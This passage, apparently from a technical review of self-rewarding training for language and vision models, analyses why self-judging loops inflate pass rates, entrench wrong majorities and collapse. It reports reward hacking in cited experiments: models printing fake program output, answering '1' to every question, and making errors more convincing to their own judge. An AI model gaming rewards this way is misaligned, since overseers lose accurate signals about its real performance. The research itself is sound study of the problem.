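The two words led to different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model began with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and gave an arbitrary number as the output, though nobody had run it. Writing the fake program and output always earned the reward, whereas doing the sum earned it only when the result was right.

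The selection rule assumes that training can raise or lower each kind of answer separately. In practice, a network learns methods that it applies across questions, and one method can produce both correct answers and visible errors. Suppose the policy in the earlier example has two methods. Careful working produces all the correct answers and all the visible errors, while a glib shortcut produces all the invisible errors. The blind judge accepts 66% of the careful answers and 100% of the glib ones. If training can only shift the balance between the two methods, the shortcut's share of answers rises from 20% to 66% in five rounds, and accuracy falls from 50% to 21%.

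This is a worst case, because real training can also improve the careful working. Still, it weakens the conclusion that an error grows without limit only when the judge prefers it to a correct answer. If the judge gives an undetected error the same score as a correct answer, a method that reliably produces the error will score higher on average than one that is only sometimes right. The risk is greatest on hard questions, because genuine attempts at them fail more often.

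Egashira and colleagues measure this with a *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a given pattern. It is positive if those answers tend to be more correct than the others in their group. They repeated the experiment with many three-token patterns as triggers. Patterns that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare patterns with a negative advantage tended to disappear before doing harm. So a harmful error is more likely to take over if the policy already makes it often.

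These experiments show how training responds to a given fault, but not which faults a language model has when it acts as the judge. The checker was a program with faults written in by hand, and the only task was arithmetic.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Wrongly rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones, which rewards the policy for its mistakes. A policy can often get around a wrongful rejection by presenting the right answer in another way. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every answer it classified as English, including the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. After a delay, both models improved at the sums.

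Tan and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They kept total reward error constant and varied how much of it was over-reward, meaning credit for wrong answers. More over-reward led to lower final accuracy. Rad and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With a difference of 30 points between the two rates, the model reached 16.0% when all the mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when all were false acceptances. The gap is small, but it matters for self-rewarding loops because Tan and colleagues saw rewards drift towards over-reward as training went on.

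### What else can change the outcome

So far we have treated the judge's acceptance rates as fixed. In a self-rewarding loop they can change, because the judge may change and the policy can produce new errors. Tan and colleagues varied how closely the reward followed the policy's own current predictions. Following them more closely helped when the policy's majority answer was right and did more harm when that answer was wrong. The same loop can therefore correct the answer to one question and entrench an error on another, and an average over all questions may hide both effects.

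If a judge is frozen while the policy improves, it may also miss a larger share of the policy's remaining errors. Song and colleagues had models of different sizes check each other's answers, and found that a given judge was less useful for filtering the answers of a stronger model, whose errors were harder to detect.

A penalty for moving away from a reference model limits this growth. If the preferring judge's acceptance rates serve as rewards, invisible errors receive 0.15 more reward than correct answers. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the ideal solution multiplies the ratio of invisible errors to correct answers by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, after which the ratio stops growing. Rad and colleagues likewise find that the penalty replaces a complete takeover with a stable mixture of right and wrong answers, though a weak penalty can leave almost all the answers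 wrong.

This protection depends on keeping the original model as the reference. In the iterative loops that Song and colleagues describe, the reference is the model from the previous round, so the ratio would grow by a factor of 4.5 each round, or about 90-fold after three rounds. A penalty whose reference changes each round slows the growth of the error but doesn't limit it.

### The ceiling on the judge–truth gap

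However the errors spread, there is a limit to how far the judge can overrate the policy. The judge's pass rate consists of the correct answers and the wrong answers that it accepts, and subtracting the policy's accuracy $A$ gives Zhou's equation for the judge–truth gap. With FNR for the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, it reads:

$$\text{gap} = (1-A)\,\text{FPR} - A\,\text{FNR}$$

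The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects no correct one. The false-positive rate is then 1 and the false-negative rate 0, which gives the bound that Zhou derives:

$$\text{gap} \leq 1 - A$$

The blind judge ends at this ceiling. It passes 100% of the policy's answers, and 71.4% of them are correct, so the gap is 28.6 points, the entire share of wrong answers. If the policy were right 95% of the time, no judge could produce a gap of more than 5 points. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a good judge when the policy is accurate.

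Zhou also predicts the largest possible gap from the policy's accuracy before training, because accuracy barely moved in most of Zhou's own experiments. That prediction fails if accuracy falls. With the preferring judge, the starting accuracy of 50% suggests a gap of at most 50 points, but after ten rounds the pass rate is 90% and accuracy is 31%, a gap of 59 points. The gap is still within the bound, which rose to 69 points as accuracy fell.

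### What the theory of self-improvement guarantees

The loop can improve a model even though it brings in no outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this improvement as *sharpening*. A model may give a good answer only occasionally but still score it highly. Training shifts probability towards high-scoring answers, so the model gives them more often, using knowledge it already had.

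Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the logarithm of the model's probability for a whole response. In their experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often gave better results than the usual method of picking the most probable token at each step. On a set of mathematics problems, one model's correct responses were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. Sharpening helps in such cases, but it strengthens a confident mistake just as effectively. Suppose that a model has three possible responses to the shirt question, €48 with a probability of 50%, the correct €50 with 30% and €32 with 20%. With β at 1, each round of sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. €48 rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two, while €50 falls to 24% and then 11%.

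In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated rounds of self-rewarding training converge, and they present this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Under their assumptions, the final model gives a high probability to its own most likely answer on most questions, and the effect of a poor starting point fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

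But a "poor" starting point here means a model that spreads its probability thinly over many answers, not one that is often wrong. The theorem guarantees consistency without reference to the correct answer, so a model that gave €48 with 99% probability would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds are not meant to match any outside preference. Their theorem is good evidence that such loops settle down, but it does not rule out their settling on a mistake.

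Song and colleagues use correct answers to measure the benefit of self-judging. Their *generation–verification gap* is the accuracy of the policy's answers after the judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus the accuracy before. For the blind judge in the example, the gap is 18.5 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.3 in the third. It also shrank in real models. When Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the models' own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size.

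A gap of zero means the judge's filtering no longer raises accuracy, which can happen while many answers are still wrong. Song and colleagues also found that after several rounds the models were less likely to produce even one correct answer in many attempts. They suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers and may have settled on wrong ones for some questions.

The gap can also be close to zero from the start. On trivia questions it was below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, only the largest models gained substantially. In these cases the models lack the needed ability, and more rounds of training would not help.

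### Where a biased judge leads

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a model trained repeatedly on data that an imperfect verifier has filtered. The model performs linear regression, which means it estimates a set of unknown numbers from noisy data. In each round the model generates new data, the verifier discards whatever looks inconsistent with the range of values it treats as plausible for those numbers, and the model is fitted again to the rest. They prove that, with enough data in each round, the estimate converges to the centre of that range. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the value the estimate converges to.

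A simple example shows why early progress can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's beliefs centre on 12, the model starts at 7, and each round halves its distance from 12. The estimates are 9.5, 10.75, 11.4 and so on, approaching 12. The error falls from 3 to 0.5 in the first round, then grows towards 2. The model still ends up better than it began, but it would have ended up worse if it had started at 9, with an error of 1.

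Yi and colleagues found related behaviour in a small image generator that they trained on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. With a strong verifier, the generator improved quickly and then plateaued, while with weaker ones it plateaued early or got worse. These verifiers had outside information, however, because they were trained on real digits. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge's beliefs come from the same model as the errors, so there is less reason to expect those beliefs to be centred nearer the truth than the policy's starting point.

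### The history of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already found that true performance rises and then falls under a flawed reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. They used one fixed reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a policy against an imitation, moving it further from its starting point, its score from the fixed model first rose, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then declined.

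Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. If $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ the distance that the policy may move, measured by KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that point, the policy risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. More data raises the limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

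Aouad and colleagues did not study self-rewarding loops, but their formula suggests a reason for caution. Each round of self-judging can move the policy further from its starting point, which increases $K$. $M$ stays the same because the model's own verdicts add no new comparisons from the people or tests it is meant to satisfy.

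## Reasoning: rewarding confident mistakes

Egashira and colleagues wrote their checker's faults by hand. Zhou instead had a language model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems, trained it on the verdicts, and separately recorded which answers were right. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

### A rising pass rate and flat accuracy

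The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. In each of two rounds, the policy answered 128 training questions four times each, and the same model graded every answer from 0 to 1 without a reference solution. Answers graded 0.5 or higher counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

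Zhou's scoring prompt put correctness first, unlike Yuan and colleagues'. It instructed the judge to solve the problem independently and base the main grade on whether the final answer was right, with a separate grade for the quality of the reasoning.

Zhou then checked the policy's answers to 1,319 test questions against the hidden answer key. The table shows the results. The figures after training are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

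| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| True accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |

Zhou reports that in one of the runs, the judge's false-positive rate on the full test set rose from 65% to 91%, while it accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, at a little over 1,000, but the policy's mistakes became more convincing, and the judge accepted about 950 of them after training, up from about 680.

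The share of answers with errors that the judge missed therefore rose from about 51% to about 72%. These errors mostly replaced ones that the judge would have caught, and the share of correct answers barely fell.

The judge could have become more lenient during training, since it is the same model as the policy. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade answers the policy gave to 128 sampled questions before and after training. Its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had changed. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so length bias does not explain the rise. These later answers were neatly laid out and contained arithmetic errors. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers from the trained policy than from the original.

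Most of these errors seem to come from the model deferring to the candidate answer. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems when it works without seeing a candidate answer, so it usually has the ability to reject a wrong one. Zhou also capped each verdict at 256 tokens, which may have contributed by limiting the model's room to work through the problem.

### Why accuracy did not rise

The simple selection rule predicts a better outcome. The judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so a policy that learned to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions would have improved its accuracy from 21% to 28% in one round.

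A control experiment helps explain why this didn't happen. Zhou kept the algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches to the answer key instead of the judge's verdict. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the judge–truth gap moved by less than 1 point. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy was flat. The judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate, since DPO on the same questions did not produce it when the reward was accurate.

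In the control, the policy gained only 3 points in accuracy even with perfect rewards, probably because it had to answer with very little working and trained on few questions. Learning to present a wrong answer well was apparently easier than learning to calculate the right one. The selection rule doesn't account for this difference, because it treats every kind of answer as equally easy to make more common.

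### Where the effect weakens

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the policy's reasoning mode and requiring a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. GSM8K is normally easy for a model of this size, which would leave little room for a gap, since the gap can't exceed the share of answers that were wrong before training. The table compares this setting with others.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
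|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

With normal reasoning, the gap fell to about 9 points, though this figure comes from a single run on a variant of GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the judge slightly underrated the policy.

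The judge was still unreliable despite the smaller gap, accepting 54% of wrong answers after training in the normal-reasoning setting.

Models also fail without the artificial step of suppressing their reasoning, when problems are hard for them. Zhou tested this case on 30 problems from the AIME 2024 competition, without any training. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 solutions to each problem and then judged them itself. For the solutions it preferred, its pass rate exceeded their true accuracy by 35 points. This evidence is rougher, because about a third of the solutions contained no readable final answer. Among complete, readable solutions, the gap for a single solution was 14 points.

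Developers most want new training signals for problems that their models usually get wrong. The judge may also do worse on these problems than on GSM8K, where it could have found the answer by itself. If a problem is too hard for the model even with full reasoning, the judge is likely to be unable to recognize a wrong answer, as well as inclined to defer to it.

### Which models inflate their scores

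The gap was large at every size of Qwen3 that Zhou tested with reasoning suppressed, from 64 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 53 points at 14 billion. To predict where the gap will be largest, Zhou multiplies the starting false-positive rate by the policy's error rate, which gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted before training. This works for broad comparisons. For example, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and its pass rate and accuracy diverged less during training.

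The starting score predicts the gap less well within the Qwen3 family. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest starting score of the four, 0.30, but ended with the second-largest gap, 62 points. Its judge was the strictest at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but training raised this to 93%. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that a checker's starting false-positive rate poorly predicted the damage.

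The result also depends on the random seed. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma 3 12B, changing only the seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. A developer who ran the experiment only once could easily have concluded that Gemma did not have this problem.

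The Gemma runs are another reason not to look for one telltale style. In the three inflated runs, Gemma's answers grew longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The errors that Qwen's judge accepted had instead become shorter.

### Noise, coupling and skew

A judge–truth gap shows that the rewards are wrong overall, but not how the mistakes affect training. Tan and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, use three measures for this. *Noise* is the average distance between the reward an answer receives and the reward it deserves:

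$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^{*}|$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers to a question, $r_i$ the reward that answer $i$ receives, and $r_i^{*}$ the reward from an answer key.

*Coupling* measures how closely the rewards follow the policy's own predictions:

$$\text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde{r}_i|$$

The term $\tilde{r}_i$ is the reward that answer $i$ would get if the reward were computed only from the policy's own answers, for example by majority vote. Coupling is 1 when the reward depends only on those answers.

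*Skew* compares two kinds of mistake, under-reward of correct answers and over-reward of wrong ones:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\text{under-reward}}{\text{over-reward}} - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The share of correct answers is $a$. If reward mistakes affected right and wrong answers equally often, the two fractions would be equal and the skew would be zero. A negative skew means the mistakes favour wrong answers.

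Suppose a policy answers a question 16 times. Ten answers give the same wrong result, four are correct, and the other two each give a different wrong result. A majority vote rewards the ten wrong answers.

| Kind of answer | Number | Reward from the vote | Reward deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Other errors | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 16 rewards are wrong, so the noise is 14/16, or 0.875. Only the two unpopular errors receive the correct reward. Coupling is 1 because the policy's votes determine every reward. Under GRPO, each popular wrong answer has an advantage of about +0.8 and each correct answer about −1.3, so the update makes the correct answer less likely.

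If the ten matching answers had been correct, the noise would have been zero. A confident majority therefore gives either very good rewards or very bad ones, and the more answers agree on a mistake, the worse the rewards are. With 14 votes for the wrong answer and one for the correct one, the noise is 0.94. If all 16 answers are wrong in the same way, the noise reaches 1, but every reward is equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from the question. Voting on this question then neither reinforces the mistake further nor corrects it.

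The skew in the example is 4/10 minus 4/12, or about 0.07, which is close to balanced, but it becomes clearly negative when questions are pooled. Suppose the pool includes a second question that the policy answers correctly all 16 times. The vote makes no mistakes on that question, so the first fraction stays at 0.4. But 20 of the 32 answers are now correct, so the second fraction rises to 20/12, or 1.67, and the skew falls to about −1.3. Wrong answers are often rewarded, but correct answers rarely lose their reward because most of them come from questions on which the vote is right.

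A softer reward, equal to each answer's share of the votes, reduces the noise in the original example from 0.875 to 0.59. But it adds noise when the majority is right. With ten correct answers, four that share a mistake and two other errors, the noise is 0.30 rather than zero.

### Repairing the rewards

Tan and colleagues used these measures in the controlled experiment that showed the harm of over-reward and of rewards that closely follow a wrong majority. They trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificial arithmetic problems and corrupted accurate rewards to vary noise, coupling and skew separately. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse.

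In real self-rewarding loops on the same problems, noise built up as the rewards drifted towards over-reward. Rewards from votes were almost completely coupled to the policy. A judging step reduced this coupling overall, but the coupling could remain high on wrong answers.

They then ran majority-vote training and used the answer key to repair some of its mistakes. The table shows the final test accuracy.

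| Mistakes repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of rewards to wrong answers | 66.6% |
| 30% of rewards to wrong answers | 75.4% |
| 50% of rewards to wrong answers | 83.1% |
| All rewards to wrong answers | 96.0% |
| All missing rewards for correct answers | 74.8% |

Removing 30% of the undeserved rewards helped about as much as restoring every missing one. Tan and colleagues conclude that undeserved rewards are the main obstacle. But the comparison doesn't show that each undeserved reward does more harm than a missing one, because majority voting produced more undeserved rewards than missing ones.

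The 16-answer example suggests why the repairs have such different effects. Removing the ten undeserved rewards leaves all 16 answers with a reward of 0, so the question drops out of training. Restoring the four missing rewards instead gives both the correct answer and the popular wrong one a reward of 1, so the update makes both more likely. With every undeserved reward removed, the model therefore trains only on questions where the majority is right. On this reading, much of the harm arises because majority voting cannot skip a question.

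### Higher averages and lost answers

Tan and colleagues also compared different rewards on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 problems. They then gave it eight attempts at each problem in six other benchmarks. The second column shows the average share of correct attempts, and the third shows the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

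| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of votes | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Self-judging nearly halved the model's accuracy. It also lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on another set of mathematics problems, from 13.5% to 10.9%. But it improved a small Qwen model from 41.5% to 48.3% on the artificial arithmetic, and a larger one from 48.7% to 52.8% on a test covering 14 academic subjects. So a written self-verdict is sometimes better than no training, though it was the weakest reward on both sets of competition-style benchmarks.

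Sharing the reward among the answers did worse than the plain majority vote. It reduced noise on questions where the majority is wrong, but that evidently did not make up for the weaker signal on other questions.

Training on the majority vote raised average accuracy by 7 points but lowered by almost 8 points the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed. This can happen because training makes the model repeat the same answers. It gives correct answers more consistently on questions it usually got right, but stops giving occasional correct answers on the others.

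The arithmetic results show this most clearly. Before training, the model averaged 41.5%, but at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 89.2% of questions. After majority-vote training, the average rose to 57.4%, while the share of questions with at least one correct attempt fell to 60.2%. The two figures are close because the model now gave nearly the same answer every time. It failed on all 16 attempts for about 40% of questions, up from 11%. Training with true labels raised the figures to 93.2% and 95.5%, so the model was able to learn the correct answers.

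This is the same tendency as in sharpening. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under majority-vote rewards, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

### How often the majority outvotes a correct answer

The harm depends on how often a correct answer is among the sampled solutions but loses the vote. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) counted such cases by drawing 24 solutions per question from models they did not train.

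For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the majority answer was wrong on 72 of 1,319 questions, and the correct answer was among the five most common for 49 of those 72. For Llama 3.1 8B on 500 competition problems, the majority answer was wrong on 242, and the correct answer was among the five most common for 73 of them. The majority was wrong more often on the harder problems, and when it was wrong, the correct answer was less often among the top five. A training loop that rewards the majority answer would start by penalising the correct answers that were outvoted.

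Few of these failures were due to chance in sampling. When Cai and colleagues increased the number of solutions from 24 to 56 on GSM8K, accuracy did not improve for any of three models. In these failures, the models were generally more likely to produce the wrong answer than the correct one, so the wrong answer remained more common in a larger sample.

Asking the model to reconsider did not help much either. In repeated runs, having Qwen3-4B review its solutions before the vote lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.1%. Most of the methods tested changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. A cautious method did better. It had the model solve the question again in several ways and overruled the majority only if the combined evidence favoured the runner-up. Across three models and three benchmarks, it overruled the majority 168 times, which corrected 78 answers and made 35 correct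 answers wrong. That is a net gain of 43 in more than 6,000 questions, so the models had a little usable evidence against their own majorities.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a method that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The method's reward still comes from the model's own answers, and the survey notes that agreement among those answers does not independently guarantee that they are correct.

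### From wrong majorities to one answer for everything

Majority-vote training can also fail more severely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, using the most common of its 32 answers to each problem as the label. The model's accuracy on separate competition problems at first rose about as fast as with true labels, and it peaked at roughly double its starting level. For two of the training sets, the peak was as high as with true labels.

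On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the model's reward from its own votes and its distance from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every question, surrounded by incoherent text. Training with true labels kept improving accuracy over the same period. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

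A model that answers "1" to every question earns the full reward without solving any of them, because its attempts all agree. The fake programs in Egashira and colleagues' experiment also earned the full reward on every question without solving any. Training led the model to answer "1" because all its attempts could agree on it, not because the model began with a mistaken belief that the answers were 1.

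This collapse is different from wrong majority answers becoming entrenched. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on a separate answer for nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that learning stopped once the votes were unanimous. With thousands of fresh problems, the model could always gain more reward by agreeing with itself, and giving the same answer to every problem became worthwhile.

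Two changes to the training support this explanation. The first used the original model's majority votes as labels and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Answering "1" to every question earns little reward under fixed labels, because the labels no longer change with the policy. This protects against the collapse but doesn't correct the original model's mistakes, because its wrong majority votes are still among the labels.

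In the second, they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, and accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data. They could select these problems without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities. The votes soon reached about 90% agreement, so the model could earn little more reward by becoming more consistent. Longer training might still lead to collapse, as it did on one of the easier sets.

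Majority voting can therefore look like a success or not depending on when accuracy is measured. Tan and colleagues' figure of 33.0% comes from the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model). Accuracy among the checkpoints around it had a standard deviation of almost 6 points.

### When confidence is the reward

Training with rewards based on confidence produces a similar rise and fall, often much sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two related rewards, all of which favour more predictable text. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, each reward makes the model's output less random. With self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. Training this model broke down within 20 steps with one of the other rewards and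 within 40 with the other.

Almost all of the early gain came from formatting. At the start, 291 of the model's answers were right, but 31 of these were not in the required format and so did not count. After 20 steps, 289 were right and only one of them was in the wrong format. The score had risen although the model solved no more problems. By step 40, the number of right answers had dropped to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its detailed counts add up to 261, and the totals for right and wrong answers appear to have changed places.)

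Zhang and colleagues explain the sequence as a shift from too little confidence to too much. Their example is finding the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, $-13x + 3$, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it used a quick, valid method but added $5x + 7x - 12x - 8x - 5x$ incorrectly, getting $-5x$ instead of $-13x$, and gave its answer without checking the sum.

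Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" became less frequent during training, by more than a third in this model. These words often mark a point where the model could change direction, so it has several plausible ways to continue and its confidence is low. Rewarding confidence therefore discourages such points. Shorter reasoning rescued the polynomial answer at step 40, but it also removed the check that might have caught the slip at step 80.

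Confidence and majority rewards seem to damage models in different ways. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after collapse on mathematics. With confidence rewards, the models concentrated their probability on a very small set of tokens, which also affected their performance on programming and general knowledge. With majority voting, performance on those other tasks was similar before and after. The reasoning remained largely orderly, but the model inserted a consistent wrong answer at the end. Shafayat and colleagues found incoherent text after the collapse in their experiments, so the reasoning does not always stay orderly.

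Not every model declines after 20 steps. Qwen3-4B, trained with one of the other confidence rewards, improved on MATH500 from 59.1% to 79.8% over 60 steps, although its score on a small competition exam fell. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had much more mathematical training, was still above its starting level after 80 steps with every reward. But a version of Qwen2.5-3B already trained to follow instructions got worse from the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model had little excess randomness to remove, while the mathematics model had enough knowledge to reason well with less backtracking. However, 80 steps is a short run. The larger mathematics model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes improved for at least 400 steps before it collapsed.

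## Images: training on hallucinations the judge accepts

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something that the image does not contain. *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to explain why self-rewarding training might make this worse. A model reports a cat in an image that has none, then scores its own answer. The judge has the same parameters as the policy, so it will probably make the same mistake.

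Suppose the photograph shows a sofa with a grey cushion, and the policy writes four descriptions, two of which mention a grey cat. If the judge also mistakes the cushion for a cat, it may give 1 to those two descriptions and 0 to the others for leaving the cat out. GRPO then gives the false descriptions an advantage of +1 and the accurate ones −1, and the model learns to report the cat more often. If the judge gives 1 to all four, every advantage is zero, so the error is neither reinforced nor corrected.

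In this example, the judge accepts the mistake because it cannot detect it. If the judge were only relying too much on the description, asking it directly whether there is a cat would expose the mistake. Several training methods use direct questions in this way.

### Self-scoring against frozen tools

Zhang and colleagues compared two rewards for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. One was the model's own rating of its reasoning, from 0 to 1. The other came from an object detector and other small pretrained models, which stayed frozen during training. The table gives the scores they report on MMMU (college-level questions with images), HallBench (questions designed to provoke hallucinations) and V\*Bench (questions about fine visual details).

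| Reward | MMMU | HallBench | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3 | 48.3 | 78.5 |
| The model's own score | 55.2 | 46.1 | 77.8 |
| Frozen tools | 67.6 | 59.4 | 80.6 |

Self-scoring improved general reasoning but made hallucinations slightly worse, while the tools improved both. But the HallBench figure in the first row seems to be wrong. In the paper's main table, the 3-billion-parameter model scores 48.3 and the 7-billion-parameter model scores 56.0. The other two figures in the row are for the larger model. This looks like a copying error, and the same supplement also has ChartQA scores in a column labelled MME.

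With 56.0 as the starting point, self-scoring lowered the HallBench score by 9.9 points rather than 2.2, and the tools raised it by 3.4 rather than 11.1. The correction makes self-scoring look far more harmful and the tools much less helpful. The difference between the two trained models is still 13.3 points.

The tools' check on the image works in three steps. A program extracts the things that the reasoning mentions, a detector called DETR draws boxes around objects in the image, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, compares each mention with each box. The visual score is the average of the best matches:

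$$s_{\text{vis}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{i}\, \cos\big(f(r_i), f(m_j)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of mentions, $m_j$ is a mention, $r_i$ is the contents of a box, and $f$ is the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent a mention or the contents of a box. The cosine is higher when the two lists are more alike.

This score doesn't establish whether a cat is present, because if the image contains a dog, the word "cat" may match the dog's box fairly well. Averaging also dilutes a single error. If nine real objects each score 0.30 and the invented cat scores 0.20, the average falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. For the first step, Zhang and colleagues suggest a named-entity recogniser such as spaCy's, but such programs normally look for the names of people, places and organisations, so an ordinary word like "cat" might never reach the detector.

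The comparison also changes more than the source of the visual signal. The tools supply four other scores that don't involve the image: two for agreement between reasoning and answer, one for avoiding repetition, and one for logical consistency between steps. When Zhang and colleagues removed the visual score, the model's average over six benchmarks fell from 81.4 to 78.5, still well above the 74.8 before training. Removing the consistency score lowered the average slightly more. They report only averages for these versions, so the detector's share of the HallBench gain is unknown.

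Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can report objects that aren't there and that CLIP is weak at judging combinations, such as which object has which colour. As a safeguard, they weight the reward by the policy's confidence, but they give two incompatible formulas. The one in the main text reduces the reward for very confident answers, while the one in the supplement has the opposite sign and reduces it for uncertain answers. If the model reported a cat with great confidence, the first formula would weaken the reward and the second would leave it almost intact.

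### An image–text score inside the reward

An earlier method used CLIP more directly. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The model wrote descriptions one sentence at a time, and each candidate sentence $s$ received the reward

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

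The term $R_T$ is the probability the model itself gives the sentence, $R_I$ is CLIP's score for how well the sentence fits the image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A sentence about the cat has a probability of 0.9 but a relevance of only 0.3, and a sentence about the cushion has a probability of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.6. The cat sentence ranks higher on the model's own probability alone, but with $\lambda$ at 0.9 it scores 0.36 and the cushion sentence scores 0.59. The method builds complete descriptions from high-scoring and low-scoring sentences, pairs the best with the worst, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.

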